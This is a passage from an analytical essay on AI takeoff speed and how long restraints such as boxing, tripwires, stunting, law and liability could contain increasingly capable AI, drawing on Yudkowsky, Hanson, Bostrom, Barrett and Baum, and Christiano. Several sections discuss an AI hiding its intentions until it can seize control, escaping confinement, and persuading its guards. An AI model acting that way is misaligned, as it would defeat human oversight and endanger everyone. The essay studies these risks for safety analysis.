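These numbers are illustrative, not estimates, but they support Yudkowsky's point about the shape of the curve. Steady exponential growth requires *a* to be exactly 1. If it is even slightly higher or lower, growth eventually speeds up or slows down, but that can take a while. In all three cases, including the one that ends in an explosion, the first eightfold rise takes between about two and five years, which is a human timescale.

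The pace could be much faster. If k were 100 times as large, the first rise in the explosive case would take about a week. To show that AI won't improve on a human timescale, one therefore needs a reason to expect a large k, which the shape of the curve doesn't provide. The overhang argument might provide one if someone could say how large the overhang is. The wiki page's author was puzzled by the same issue and had the impression that people who model takeoff mathematically usually get a soft takeoff.

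In the explosive case, suppose a system's work becomes valuable at a capability of 1 and a restraint holds up to 8. The restraint then lasts 1.85 years, about 65 per cent of the time until capability theoretically becomes infinite. If the work became valuable only at 64 and the restraint held up to 512, the ratio would still be eight, but the restraint would last only 12 weeks. Its useful life therefore depends on where those two points lie on the curve, as well as on the ratio between them. Doubling a restraint's ceiling also adds much more time at lower levels of capability. Raising it from 8 to 16 adds three and a half months, while raising it from 512 to 1,024 adds about two weeks.

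A fast enough curve can also look like a series of jumps. If a developer releases a new system every six months along the same explosive curve, the capabilities of the first six are about 1, 1.5, 2.4, 4.4, 11 and 64. The early steps are small, and a restraint with a ceiling of 8 holds for the first four systems. The fifth exceeds the ceiling, and the sixth is almost six times as capable as the fifth. The underlying growth is smooth, but people who test only the released systems would see larger and larger jumps. Testing more often would keep the steps small for as long as the testers could keep up.

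### Time to react

Another commenter, answering the question about six months, thought that was an unlikely high-end estimate. Even if takeoff lasted that long, the commenter argued, humans would probably be unable to react, because the AI could stay hidden until it was ready to take control very suddenly. This argument is about concealment, though the debate was largely about speed. If it is right, extra months would do little for restraints that depend on somebody noticing a problem, such as shutdown or legal enforcement. Isolation and limits on access can be in place beforehand, so they depend less on anyone noticing, but they still fail if the AI is capable enough to get round them.

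Hanson remarked that if a takeoff lasted two years and the AI was visible after one, the world might have a year to destroy it. The time available to react is the length of the takeoff minus the time the AI stays hidden. Phil_Goetz6 saw a further reason for hope in Yudkowsky's account. If the explosion has to wait until an AI can rewrite a textbook on AI, people might have years or decades of warning while weaker systems approach that level. A late threshold makes the jump more dangerous but gives people longer to study and restrain the systems that come before it.

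In 2013 Yudkowsky wrote that if an AI can grow quickly by human standards, strategies that rely on humans restraining or punishing it are unlikely to succeed "in the long run". As in 2001, he did not say how long that was. He deliberately left out whether monitoring could prevent an intelligence explosion, because he was tired of people citing monitoring to dismiss the explosion and then denying the explosion to dismiss failures of monitoring. This was a sensible way to study growth, but it means that *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* claims only that restraints are unlikely to last if growth is fast, and offers no independent evidence that they would fail.

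How much to rely on restraints also depends on what happens if the forecast is wrong. Phil_Goetz6 gave an example with two possible situations, one with a 90 per cent chance of occurring and the other with a 10 per cent chance. A strategy that gives people a 1 per cent chance of surviving the likely situation, but kills them in the unlikely one they would otherwise have survived, raises their overall chance of survival by less than one percentage point and lowers it by ten. Work on an AI's goals need not have this effect, but it could if people were so sure of a hard takeoff that they neglected the restraints that would have protected them in a slow one.

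## Robin Hanson's reply: gradual progress, law and repair as problems appear

Robin Hanson agreed with Yudkowsky that machines would eventually do nearly all mental work better than people, but he doubted that one small project could get there alone. By "foom" he meant a local explosion, in which a single AI and its team start out tiny by world standards and, within hours to months, become more powerful than everyone else combined. Yudkowsky's keyhole argument was about how fast an AI improves, but Hanson's reply was mostly about how far it gets ahead of others, which determines who can still restrain it.

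### Why one project should not outrun the world

In November 2008 Hanson asked his readers to imagine an investor reading the business plan of an invented company called UberTool. The company plans to make tools that help improve other tools, keep the improvements to itself, and continue until it can suddenly emerge and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince the investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

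The closest real case Hanson knew of was that of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. Engelbart's team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. In a post collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Hanson explained that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

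Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was too weak because so little of the team's output increased its ability to make further improvements. This answer is reasonable, since Engelbart's tools helped people whose brains stayed the same, which makes the case weaker evidence about an AI that does the thinking itself.

Hanson also argued that a winner is more likely to pull far ahead of its competitors when success depends on a few crucial design choices rather than many small ones. Leaks, shared standards and trade in parts all narrow the gap. He granted that leads had sometimes been enormous, since our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth. Farming and industry spread much more evenly, which he attributed mainly to information leaking more easily. At the trading firm Jane Street in 2011, he and Yudkowsky debated in person whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion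 would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first movers in the farming and industrial revolutions had.

Hanson set out the argument again in 2014, after reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. In his view, "intelligence" is just a name for being good at many mental tasks, which both brains and computers do by combining specialised modules. A system that innovates well across the board probably needs thousands of good modules, so there is no single place to improve it. Hanson had spent nine years as an AI researcher and had never seen one reasonable overall design do hugely better than another. He compared believers in foom to someone in the year 1000 who hears that "industry" is coming and involves iron and coal, and who pictures a blacksmith forging an industry and threatening the town with it.

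A team that improves a module usually sells access to it, which pays for more research and lets others build on the work. A secretive project keeps its lead but gives up this income. If it starts with a ten-thousandth of the world's capacity to innovate, it must double its capacity about 13 more times than everyone else does to catch up with the rest of the world. To do this in four weeks while the rest of the world barely advances, it must double about every two days. A general speed-up in AI research would not be enough, because it would speed up the project's rivals too.

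Yudkowsky and Bostrom expected a few breakthroughs big enough to provide such a lead. Hanson replied in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022) that progress is often lumpy within a narrow technology, but the lumps average out over a broad one. He argued that "mental tasks" is a broader category than energy or transport.

Large language models are mixed evidence for Hanson's argument. One general training method gives them a wide range of skills, which would be surprising if every skill needed its own carefully built module. But several firms soon had similar models, as Hanson would have predicted. In 2023 he added that even a model with human-level performance could not foom unless it was also very good at designing and testing new kinds of AI.

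### When no project jumps ahead

In December 2008 Hanson split the problem of friendliness into unfriendly projects, which might win a race and treat the losers badly, and unfriendly products, which might rebel against their makers.

Hanson suggested ordinary remedies for projects, such as sharing information or buying shares in rivals. He had been playing Imperial, a board game in which the players are bankers who lend money to warring nations. A banker whose nation is threatened can fight or buy control of the attacker.

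Yudkowsky said his main concern was products. Hanson thought a project already had good reason to stop its own creations from rebelling. But if they were extremely destructive, the project might enjoy most of the benefits while others suffered most of the harm, and he allowed that this might justify some wider regulation. He thought the main danger was poor judgement, especially by the most overconfident project leaders, and suggested that prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, might help to correct it.

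With many projects, one of those leaders is likely to turn up eventually. If each of 50 projects had an independent 1 per cent chance of losing control of a dangerous AI, the chance of at least one loss would be about 40 per cent. A single loss might end humanity in Yudkowsky's scenario, but in Hanson's the escaped AI has no great lead, and the rest of the world can fight back with AI of its own. Humanity can then survive a mistake by the first project, as long as the world is able to contain the AI from the worst one.

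### Law in place of shared values

In October 2009, Hanson advised preferring law to values. He had asked his students what kind of robots they wanted, and most wanted them short, stupid, short-lived and easy to kill. Two dozen experts at a workshop were happy to have very capable robots, but mostly agreed that the robots must have the right values. Hanson thought both groups had overlooked what people want when they choose a country to move to, which is to earn a living and buy good things cheaply, without fear of robbery or murder. They don't look for a country where everyone is feeble, or study how the inhabitants answer surveys about values.

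He applied this to two periods. In the "early to intermediate era", when robots are not vastly more capable than people, he wanted them to be as capable as possible, so long as they were peaceful and obeyed the law. He argued that if robots get what they want mainly through trade, it doesn't much matter what they want. In the later era, robots are vastly more capable and humans have few skills to sell. Hanson compared humans then to people choosing a country to retire to. Humans would need the robots to respect their property, and he thought they could live comfortably on their savings if the robots used the same law among themselves as they used with humans.

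Law is a plausible restraint in the early era. Police, courts and other robots can stop an offender, and a robot that breaks the law loses customers and partners.

The later era is much harder because humans can no longer enforce the law against robots, so the robots must do it themselves. Unlike a lock or an off switch, this restraint can grow stronger as robots improve, because each new generation can police its own members. But it grows stronger for disputes between robots, and humans benefit only if the robots keep treating them as parties to the same law. Hanson made that a condition but gave little reason to expect it.

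His comparison with pensioners is also weaker than it looks. Pensioners can vote, they have younger relatives, and most workers expect to retire one day, whereas a robot will never become a human. A robot might still worry that if robots seize human property, its own could be next, which is probably the best argument on Hanson's side. Yet people have often protected property among themselves while taking it from outsiders, and robots could easily tell who the humans were. Hanson's own post also contains an awkward precedent for his view. He said people don't really like wild animals because they don't obey laws and are hard to deal with productively.

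A commenter asked why, if we can build robots that value obeying the law, we shouldn't give them other good values too. If nobody can punish the robots, their respect for the law is itself a goal. So in the later era, Hanson's proposal relies either on the robots' goals or on their finding it useful to include us, and people can't control either from outside. A slow takeoff would lengthen the early era but wouldn't solve this problem.

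Hanson also aimed for less than Yudkowsky did. He wrote in 2017 that every generation slowly loses control of the world to the next, and that wills and contracts have never prevented it. He thought the problem of keeping humans in charge of all their successors was very hard and "not obviously worth solving". Law that works may satisfy someone who wants a secure retirement, but it will not satisfy someone who wants humans to keep deciding what happens.

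### The case for waiting

In the same 2017 post, Hanson argued that foom was the main reason for society at large to work on AI risk so early. Firms, cities and nations are already more powerful than any individual and, in his view, smarter, yet law, competition, social norms and politics mostly keep them in check. If AI develops similarly, each organisation should look after its own systems, and outsiders can deal with most problems as they arise. If a single AI can suddenly overpower everyone, those checks fail, and safety depends on its initial design.

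In *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), recorded by the research group AI Impacts, Hanson connected the lumpiness of progress to timing. Suppose AI is due in 200 years on average. If it arrives in one lump at a random moment, it has about a 1-in-200 chance of arriving each year, or nearly 10 per cent over the next 20 years. Hanson agreed that this would justify starting now. If it arrives through many small steps, it might come 10 per cent earlier or later than expected, so the next 20 years are safe. As evidence that progress is gradual, he pointed to locomotives, whose record performance rose fairly smoothly, and to academic papers, where the few most cited account for a small share of all citations. He acknowledged that AlphaGo was a lump, but said it was no bigger than others in 70 years of computing.

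Waiting also has advantages, since people will know more later and can invest the money in the meantime. How to control something usually depends on its details. Hanson (2022), in *Foom update*, observed that nobody in the year 1000 could have done much useful thinking about how to control cars or international courts.

In 2022 Hanson gave the example of a taxi firm that uses an AI to schedule its cars. If the AI stops sending cars to where passengers are waiting, the firm soon notices and replaces it. An AI that runs a whole firm or army could do more damage before its owners cut off its supplies, but people already deal with managers and generals who stop answering to their owners or governments. He saw no reason to fear a neighbour losing control to an AI more than a neighbour losing control to a human.

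The taxi example depends on the failure being obvious. If an AI scheduled cars perfectly while preparing to do something else, the firm would have no reason to replace it. Hanson's 2023 post *AI risk, again* treats hidden intentions as one of several unlikely things that foom requires. But an AI could also hide its intentions during a gradual takeoff, which would shorten the warning he counted on.

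Hanson proposed liability insurance for AI that drives cars or planes, and in 2023 suggested special liability rules for the risk of foom. Critics pointed out that nobody could sue after human extinction. But Hanson expected many near misses for every extreme disaster, such as an AI trying to hide its plans and failing, and courts could award damages for those. If there were 100 near misses for each extinction and courts valued a life at a million dollars, the damages for each near miss would have to be about $80 trillion to cover eight billion deaths. According to the blog post *Foom Liability* (2023), its author at first saw the proposal as close to a total ban. This kind of law works only if near misses come before the disaster, so it depends heavily on there being no large jump in AI capability.

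In 2019 Hanson thought human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps several. That forecast now looks far too long. He only advised waiting until there were concrete systems to work on, so without the long forecast his advice is to start work. In 2023 he could still say that chatbots were very unlike the broadly capable, self-improving agents that people feared, but that is a weaker reason to wait now that developers sell agents.

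### Wei Dai's reasons for urgency without foom

Wei Dai, a cryptographer and writer on AI risk, drafted a reply to Hanson in August 2017 and posted it in 2019. He argued that even if the whole world took off together, property rights would probably not survive a large gap in capability between humans and AIs. If he is right, law can protect humans only until that gap grows too large, and having more competing AIs would not extend the protection much.

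Dai also thought that giving an AI good values would make it more costly to design and run. If the first human-level AIs lack those values, safer ones may never catch up. Restraints have a similar problem, since a firm that checks everything its AI does may lose business to one that doesn't. One commenter replied that nobody wants a completely uncontrollable AI, so developers will solve the easier problem of basic control anyway. They might, but customers will pay only for the control they themselves need.

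Neither of these worries requires a fast takeoff, but two others depend partly on speed. AIs might take over the economy at a pace that seems slow to them but quick to us. By the time it is obvious that giving AI good values is difficult, superintelligence may also be close, and it could use propaganda or clever arguments to change what people believe and want. Dai wrote that he didn't know how he would secure his own mind, even if his property was safe. If a superintelligence persuaded the judges, voters or guards that a restraint depends on, the restraint would fail.

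Hanson answered that solving problems is "mostly a matter of total resources devoted, not time devoted", so people could wait for a warning and then devote a lot of resources to the work. Others doubted that research scales like this, since fifty mediocre physicists would not have replaced Einstein, and fifty Einsteins would not have found general relativity fifty times as fast. One commenter guessed that output in programming is proportional to time multiplied by the logarithm of the number of programmers. If safety research worked that way, compressing ten years' work by 100 people into one year would take 10^20 people. Adding people would help more if the solution were a single breakthrough that separate teams could look for independently, because each extra team would improve the odds. Dai thought some of the problems were philosophical and might take a century, but Hanson doubted that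 solving those would help much.

Another participant noted that the speed of change mattered less than whether people get enough warning and can move resources quickly enough. This describes Hanson's case better than "slow takeoff" does.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that clear warning might not be enough either. Economies and states, they say, have served human interests largely because they needed human workers and citizens. As AI replaces people, firms that use it gain money and influence, which they can use to change laws and public opinion in favour of replacing more people. Everyone might see this happening and still fail to stop it. Hanson relied on law and competition to restrain AI, but here competition drives the replacement and firms use their AI profits to shape the law. More time would allow more repair, but it would also allow human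 influence to erode further.

Hanson and his critics may also mean different things by a good outcome. Suppose total wealth doubles every three months and, without any theft, humans lose a tenth of their share with each doubling. After five years their share is about 12 per cent of what it was, but they are about 127,000 times as rich. Hanson could call that a comfortable retirement, while Dai, who worried that human values would end up with a tiny share of the universe, could call it a disaster.

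### What Hanson said about confining AI

Hanson came closest to defending confinement in his December 2008 post on projects and products. If all projects took the danger seriously, he wrote, they would show roughly the right caution and "isolate their creatures, test creature values, and slow creature development" enough to keep track of progress. He later advised owners to think about how best to control their systems, which he expected them to test and monitor.

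In these writings, Hanson defended law, competition and liability at length as restraints on AIs that trade and work in the world. He didn't argue that gradual progress would give society years of useful work from AI in a box. Others can fairly infer that from his gradualism if restraints hold at moderately superhuman levels, but he did not try to establish that they would. When he asked his students what should happen if he became a robot, they said that he should lose all human privileges, and he winced. In a 2023 essay excerpted by Arjun Panickssery (2023), he attributed the readiness to "other" AIs, or treat them as alien outsiders, partly to prejudice and partly to fear of change. Hanson's blog *Overcoming Bias* carried a post called *Don't Other AIs* in September 2026.

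Hanson long expected that the first machines of human ability would probably be brain emulations, computer models of particular human brains detailed enough to think as those people do. By 2023 he was saying only that AI might take this form or a more alien one. A law-abiding emulation is easier to imagine than a law-abiding alien AI, because it would start with human motives and roughly human abilities. But in 2014 Hanson conceded that emulations could bring a sudden gain, since one that almost works isn't much use. His case for gradual progress was therefore weakest for the technology he thought would probably come first.

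In *AI risk, again*, Hanson guessed that at some point in the next few centuries the world economy would take roughly ten years to go from doubling every 15 years to doubling every few months or faster. An even faster period might follow within a year or two. He thought a decade was plenty of time for ordinary testing to reveal problems with an AI's goals.

How long a restraint is useful during that decade depends on when it is needed. Suppose the doubling time falls from 15 years to three months, shrinking by the same percentage each year. The economy then doubles between nine and ten times during the transition, with more than three of those doublings in the last year. Economic output is not the same as AI capability, but if the two grew together, capability would take about seven years to rise eightfold at the start of the decade and about 11 months to do so at the end. A restraint on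 early, moderately capable systems might be useful for most of the decade, but one needed only for the strongest systems would be useful for less than a year, even on Hanson's timetable.

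## Containment and takeoff speed in risk surveys and Bostrom's book, 2012 to 2016

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued mostly on blogs. From about 2012, the subject also appeared in journals and books, which compared what restraints and goal-based safety could each do. The best known of these works is Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which Bill Gates and Elon Musk recommended, as Brundage notes in the review *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*.

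### Bostrom's three speeds

Bostrom measures takeoff from when a machine matches an ordinary adult with access to modern information sources to when it far surpasses all of humanity combined. He sorts takeoffs by duration, because it determines how people can respond.

| Takeoff | Length | What people have time to do | Life of an eightfold restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Decades or centuries | Try one approach after another, train experts, negotiate treaties | 3 years, if takeoff lasts 20 years |
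| Moderate | Months or years | Apply systems that already exist | 3.6 months, if takeoff lasts 2 years |
| Fast | Minutes, hours or days | Simple actions, mostly planned in advance | 7 hours, if takeoff lasts 2 days |

The last column is an illustration that does not come from Bostrom. It is calculated for a takeoff in which capability rises a millionfold at a steady rate, which is about 20 doublings, and a restraint that holds for three of them. The restraint then lasts for only 15 per cent of the takeoff, so someone who expects a two-year takeoff should not count on two years of work from restrained systems.

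Bostrom thought that in a moderate takeoff people would not have time to develop new political systems, surveillance regimes or security protocols, and would have to use existing ones. Hanson's advice to wait for concrete problems therefore works only if takeoff is slow. Bostrom largely agreed with the advice in that case. He expected better solutions to appear during the takeoff and make most early preparations obsolete. In a fast takeoff, the outcome depends on what people have already put in place, which could include automatic restraints as well as good goals.

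Bostrom thought a slow takeoff improbable, although he conceded that nothing as sudden as a fast or moderate one had ever happened outside myth and religion. His reasoning starts from an equation, which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* also sets out:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At some point, which Bostrom called the crossover, the AI starts doing most of the work of improving itself. Progress then speeds up, for the reason Yudkowsky gave, unless recalcitrance rises just as fast.

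Brundage collects several doubts about this besides Hanson's. Katja Grace used spending on technologies as a proxy for effort and found surprisingly little evidence that it strongly affects how fast they improve. This is a fair challenge to the top half of the equation, but spending is an imperfect proxy, because doubling a field's budget doesn't quickly double its supply of able researchers, whereas copying an AI might. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suspected that growing complexity might stop AI from improving, which could also explain why whales and elephants, with bigger brains than ours, are not superintelligent. If AI stopped improving below the restraint ceiling, restraints could last indefinitely.

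### "A temporary and auxiliary measure"

Bostrom divided capability control into boxing, which limits an AI's contact with the world; incentives, which give it reasons to cooperate; stunting, which limits its intelligence or information; and tripwires, which shut it down if tests detect danger. He began the chapter on giving an AI values by writing, "Capability control is, at best, a temporary and auxiliary measure." He added that unless people plan to keep a superintelligence confined forever, they will have to master motivation selection.

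Takeoff speed affects how long temporary restraints remain useful. Bostrom thought tripwires were important while an AI was under development, but very much doubted that they could constrain a full superintelligence. He suggested stunting an intermediate system to regulate how fast it gained ability, so that its makers could test it at several levels. A tripwire could also pause an AI that was improving unexpectedly fast, much like the "controlled ascent" in *Creating Friendly AI*. But if impatient managers simply switch the system back on, he wrote, they have gained no safety, even if the tripwire worked perfectly.

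Calling containment "auxiliary" has little to do with takeoff speed. Bostrom liked the idea of boxing an AI that also had modest goals, so that it would be both unable to escape and unwilling to try. Two independent safeguards are better than one at any speed. He thought physical confinement was unlikely to backfire, except by giving people a false sense of security.

Restraints might also give an AI's makers more time to shape its goals. Bostrom pointed out that a very simple AI may be unable to understand human values, while a superintelligent one may resist attempts to change its values. Its makers therefore have to act between those two points, and they have longer to do so if takeoff is slow or if a restraint can hold the system there. He did not say how far apart the two points are, and if an AI learned to resist before it could understand human values, extra time would not help.

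Bostrom linked restraint to speed most directly when he discussed incentives. Law and markets can discipline an AI only if somebody is strong enough to penalise it, so he ruled out relying on them in a fast or moderate takeoff where the winner takes all. A project six months ahead of its nearest rival would finish a three-month takeoff before the rival started, but in a 20-year takeoff the same lead would be 2.5 per cent of the total time.

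Even a stable balance of power didn't satisfy him. He compared an AI with arbitrary goals, kept in check by its neighbours, to a charitable foundation whose billionaire founder had chosen its mission with a random word generator. Such a foundation would not threaten humanity, but it would waste its money. Hanson would presumably have minded this much less, because he cared less about robots' goals so long as they obeyed the law.

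There may be no useful level of stunting. With too little, the AI may work out how to make itself smarter, and with too much it is "just another piece of dumb software". Bostrom added that a heavily stunted AI is safe but leaves the larger problem unsolved, because some other system would then set off the intelligence explosion, perhaps only slightly later. How long a restraint can delay an intelligence explosion therefore depends on the next project as well as on the restraint's own limits.

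According to a summary of his argument published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), Bostrom also held that people must have one kind of control or the other in place before an AI becomes superintelligent, because afterwards it may be too powerful to correct. This deadline applies at every takeoff speed, but in a fast takeoff it arrives almost as soon as AI reaches human level.

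### Medium-term restraints, long-term goals

Kaj Sotala, then at MIRI, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy reached a similar view in a survey of proposals for dealing with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs at or above human level across a wide range of tasks. Sotala announced the first version in July 2013 (Sotala 2013, *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*), and the physics journal *Physica Scripta* published the revised one.

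In the journal version, *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) divided the proposals into measures for society, external constraints on AGI, and safe internal designs. The medium-term proposals they found most promising were regulation, merging humans with machines, confinement, "Oracle" AIs that only answer questions, and AIs with deliberate motivational weaknesses. The most promising for the long term were AIs that learn human values and AIs with human-like architectures. Both long-term choices are internal designs, so the list includes confinement only as an interim measure.

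They sorted these proposals by time horizon, not by takeoff speed, so "medium term" might cover decades of confined systems if takeoff is slow, or an afternoon if it is fast. Their account of the danger, however, covers both fast and slow takeoff. AGIs might suddenly become far more numerous or intelligent, for much the same reasons that Yudkowsky gave. Or people might gradually hand over decisions to AGIs until the AGIs were very hard to replace, even if they had stopped obeying.

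By that gradual route, a slow takeoff can weaken restraints as well as help them. Switching off a laboratory system disrupts little, but switching off one that runs hospitals and power stations disrupts a great deal. After 20 years of growing dependence, the off switch may still work perfectly, but nobody may be willing to press it.

Sotala and Yampolskiy also mentioned the 2010 "flash crash," a stock-market plunge to which rapid automated trading contributed. Narrow systems such as trading programs sometimes do harm before a human supervisor can react. No takeoff was under way in 2010, so a machine can act too fast for humans to supervise even when its abilities are not growing.

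The survey was written before *Superintelligence* appeared, too early to take proper account of it. Both works still describe confinement as a temporary measure. Their agreement is weaker support than two independent investigations would provide, because both drew on much of the same earlier writing, including Yudkowsky's.

### Barrett and Baum's fault tree

Risk analysts use fault trees to work out how a nuclear power plant might fail. They put the disaster at the top and the failures that could cause it underneath, joined by "and" if all of them must happen and by "or" if any one is enough. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) presents such a tree for an AI that improves itself, becomes superintelligent and seizes control.

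Six conditions must all hold for a catastrophe. Superintelligence must be possible through self-improvement, somebody must build an AI that can start the process, and containment must fail. In addition, human attempts to make the AI's goals safe must fail, the AI must not make its own goals safe, and nothing must deter it from doing harm. Containment here means any measure that stops the AI from gaining enough of an advantage to dominate the world. That branch looks like this:

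- Containment fails if limits on the takeoff fail **or** containment of the superintelligence fails.
  - Limits on a hard takeoff can fail in three ways: the AI gets much more hardware, it rapidly develops faster hardware, or it rapidly develops better software.
  - Limits on a soft takeoff can fail in the same three ways, but gradually.
  - Containment of the superintelligence can fail because its makers used none or because the AI escapes.

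Limiting a takeoff is hard because each of the three routes needs its own limit. A cap on hardware, for example, does not stop software from improving. If each limit had a 90 per cent chance of holding, and the three were independent, the chance that at least one failed would be about 27 per cent.

The "or" on the top line matters even more. Suppose limits on the takeoff have a 60 per cent chance of failing and containment of the superintelligence has a 50 per cent chance, independently. Containment as a whole then fails 80 per cent of the time with "or", but 30 per cent of the time with "and". If takeoff is so fast that the limits are certain to fail, "or" means that containment as a whole is certain to fail too, however well the superintelligence itself is contained, and only the AI's goals can prevent a catastrophe. With "and", containment as a whole would still succeed half the time.

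Barrett and Baum wrote "or", but in their next sentence they say that an AI gains the decisive advantage if it becomes superintelligent *and* nobody contains it. "And" fits their definition of containment better. A superintelligence inside a box that holds hasn't gained that advantage, and an AI that never becomes superintelligent doesn't need a box built for one. A failed limit would be enough by itself to give an AI the advantage only if no box could hold a superintelligence, which is close to what Bostrom believed. But that is a claim about the restraint ceiling, and the diagram can't establish it.

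The tree separates takeoff limits, which restrict how far the AI can improve itself, from confinement, which restricts what it can do to the rest of the world. Barrett and Baum thought that enhancing human abilities could help people keep pace with a soft takeoff but not a hard one. They put confinement and the policing of AIs by other AIs on the branch about a superintelligence escaping. They allowed that people could also confine earlier and weaker systems, but the tree has no branch for the case the gradualists cared about most, in which a moderately superhuman AI does useful work under restraint for some years.

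Takeoff speed also affects how people can give an AI safe goals. Some researchers, including Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt in 2012, proposed shaping an AI's goals by training it as it grew, somewhat as parents raise a child. Barrett and Baum point out that this requires a soft takeoff, since people have no chance to interact with the AI during a hard one. In a hard takeoff, safe goals would depend on what the designers had built in beforehand.

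A hard takeoff can therefore damage both defences at once, and anyone who puts numbers into the tree has to allow for this. Imagine that hard and soft takeoffs are equally likely. In a hard one, containment fails 90 per cent of the time and attempts at safe goals fail 60 per cent of the time. In a soft one, the figures are 30 and 20 per cent. On average containment fails 60 per cent of the time and goals 40 per cent, and multiplying those averages gives a 24 per cent chance that both fail. Working out each kind of takeoff separately gives 54 per cent and 6 per cent, an average of 30. Restraints and goals back each other up less well than the averages suggest. (These figures are invented. Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities, because they thought the uncertainty was too great.)

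They also noted a trade-off in building AI earlier. The AI would run on slower hardware, so its takeoff might be softer and easier to contain, but its designers would have had less time to learn how to make its goals safe.

### A stage or a substitute

In the fault tree, all six conditions are necessary for the catastrophe, so containment that never failed would prevent it even if the AI's goals were terrible. Bostrom, and Sotala and Yampolskiy, did not expect containment to last, so they treated restraint as a stage on the way to an AI with good goals.

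The difference comes partly from the method, because a fault tree of this kind records whether a restraint fails, not when. A box that holds for five years and breaks in the sixth counts as a failure, just like one that breaks on the first day. Those five years lower the risk only if they change another branch, most obviously by giving researchers time to make the AI's goals safe. Barrett and Baum suspected that once takeoff had begun, there might not be enough time to develop an adequate theory of how to do that. The case for restraint as a temporary stage therefore depends on takeoff speed and on whether people use the time gained to work on the AI's goals.

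## Paul Christiano's case for slow takeoff and Yudkowsky's answers, 2018 to 2021

Hanson expected gradual progress partly because he pictured intelligence as thousands of separate modules. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who became the leading gradualist after him, argued for gradual progress without relying on that picture. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one that already transforms the world. If so, people should get some years with strong but imperfect systems, and restraints could have most of their effect in those years.

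Yudkowsky replied in 2021, first in a running commentary on Christiano's essay and then in a live online discussion with him. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, condensed the exchange into a single debate. The exchange was mostly about economics, history and evolution, so we have to infer much of what it implies for restraints.

### A slightly worse version comes first

Christiano argued that for most things people try to build, a slightly worse version is easier to work out. If many people are trying, and the worse version is almost as useful, somebody will build it first. So if a company can raise money to train an AI that could take over the world, somebody could probably have profited six months earlier by raising half as much to train a weaker one.

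He applied the same argument to recursive self-improvement, saying that an AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before one that is great at it. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gives the example of Codex, a program that writes code, which had probably already made AI research a little easier. He suggests thinking of research as the joint product of human and AI labour, with the human share shrinking as the AI improves. Before a breakthrough needs no human work at all, there will be a time when it needs only a few seconds of it, so removing the last human makes little difference.

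In the 2021 discussion, Christiano said he thought AI would overtake human researchers when it was about as fast as they were, and asked why this should happen only once AI could double its ability in ten seconds. He guessed that after overtaking them, AI would take about a year to become twice as useful. At that pace, a restraint that works until AI is eight times as useful would last roughly two to three years, long enough for people to test a system, find a fault and try again.

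Christiano's argument holds only if a worse version of AI is almost as useful as the better one, as well as easier to build. This isn't true of every technology. A bridge that reaches 95 per cent of the way across a river is easier to build than a whole one, but it carries no traffic. Much of the dispute was about whether AI is more like that bridge or like a car, which is still worth having if it is 5 per cent slower.

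### The four-year test

Christiano defined slow takeoff as world output doubling over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. The four-year interval has to end before the one-year interval begins, since otherwise almost any path would count as slow. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 per cent. According to Astral Codex Ten, world output now doubles about every 25 years, which is growth of just under 3 per cent a year.

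Even a takeoff that passes this test is very fast by ordinary standards. Christiano also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one, and an economy whose doublings took eight, four, two and one years would fit both predictions. After those 15 years it would be 16 times as large. If the pattern continued, the next eightfold rise would take ten and a half months. The AI researcher Richard Ngo, in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, writes that Christiano's takeoff is much faster than any mainstream view. Ngo would rather say that both Christiano and Yudkowsky expect a fast takeoff, and compare them with people like Hanson.

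The historical record only partly supports the test. Alexander points out that Britain's output grew along a fairly smooth curve through the Industrial Revolution. For AI Impacts, Kokotajlo searched estimates of past world output for doublings that were not preceded by a doubling over a period four times as long. He did not count the doubling in the 300 years after 1300, because output had already doubled within the 1,200 years up to 1200 and then declined. He did find two cases from around the time people began farming. When a commenter raised them, Christiano accepted that his threshold was less unprecedented than he had thought, though he doubted the ancient figures.

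A more basic difficulty is that AI could improve smoothly and still fail the test. The post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and the rest. If the AI part starts tiny and grows much faster, it hardly affects total output until it is nearly large enough to take over.

A reply to *A slow takeoff might still look fast* calculates how fast AI output can grow before a takeoff no longer counts as slow. If AI can do any work that humans do and its output triples every year, the first one-year doubling of the economy begins when AI produces as much as humans do. Human output stays at one unit that year while AI output grows from one unit to three, so the total goes from two to four. Over the previous four years, AI output has grown from almost nothing to match human output, which nearly doubles the economy by itself. Ordinary growth supplies the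 rest, so this takeoff barely counts as slow.

If AI's output grows tenfold a year, however, the takeoff fails Christiano's test for slowness. At the start of the first year in which the economy doubles, AI's output is an eighth of the human total, and AI has added only 12.5 per cent to the economy over the previous four years. If AI's capability grew in step with its output, it would still take about 11 months to rise eightfold. A restraint could therefore remain useful for nearly a year in a takeoff that Christiano's definition counts as fast. His test is a reasonable way to judge whether the world will notice AI before it becomes overwhelming, but it is a poor measure of how long a restraint will last.

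Yudkowsky objected to measuring output at all. He expected growth to stay at about 5 per cent a year until everyone suddenly died. He agreed that the four-year doubling would then never happen, but thought people could learn little from this about how the danger would arrive.

### Jumps in past technology

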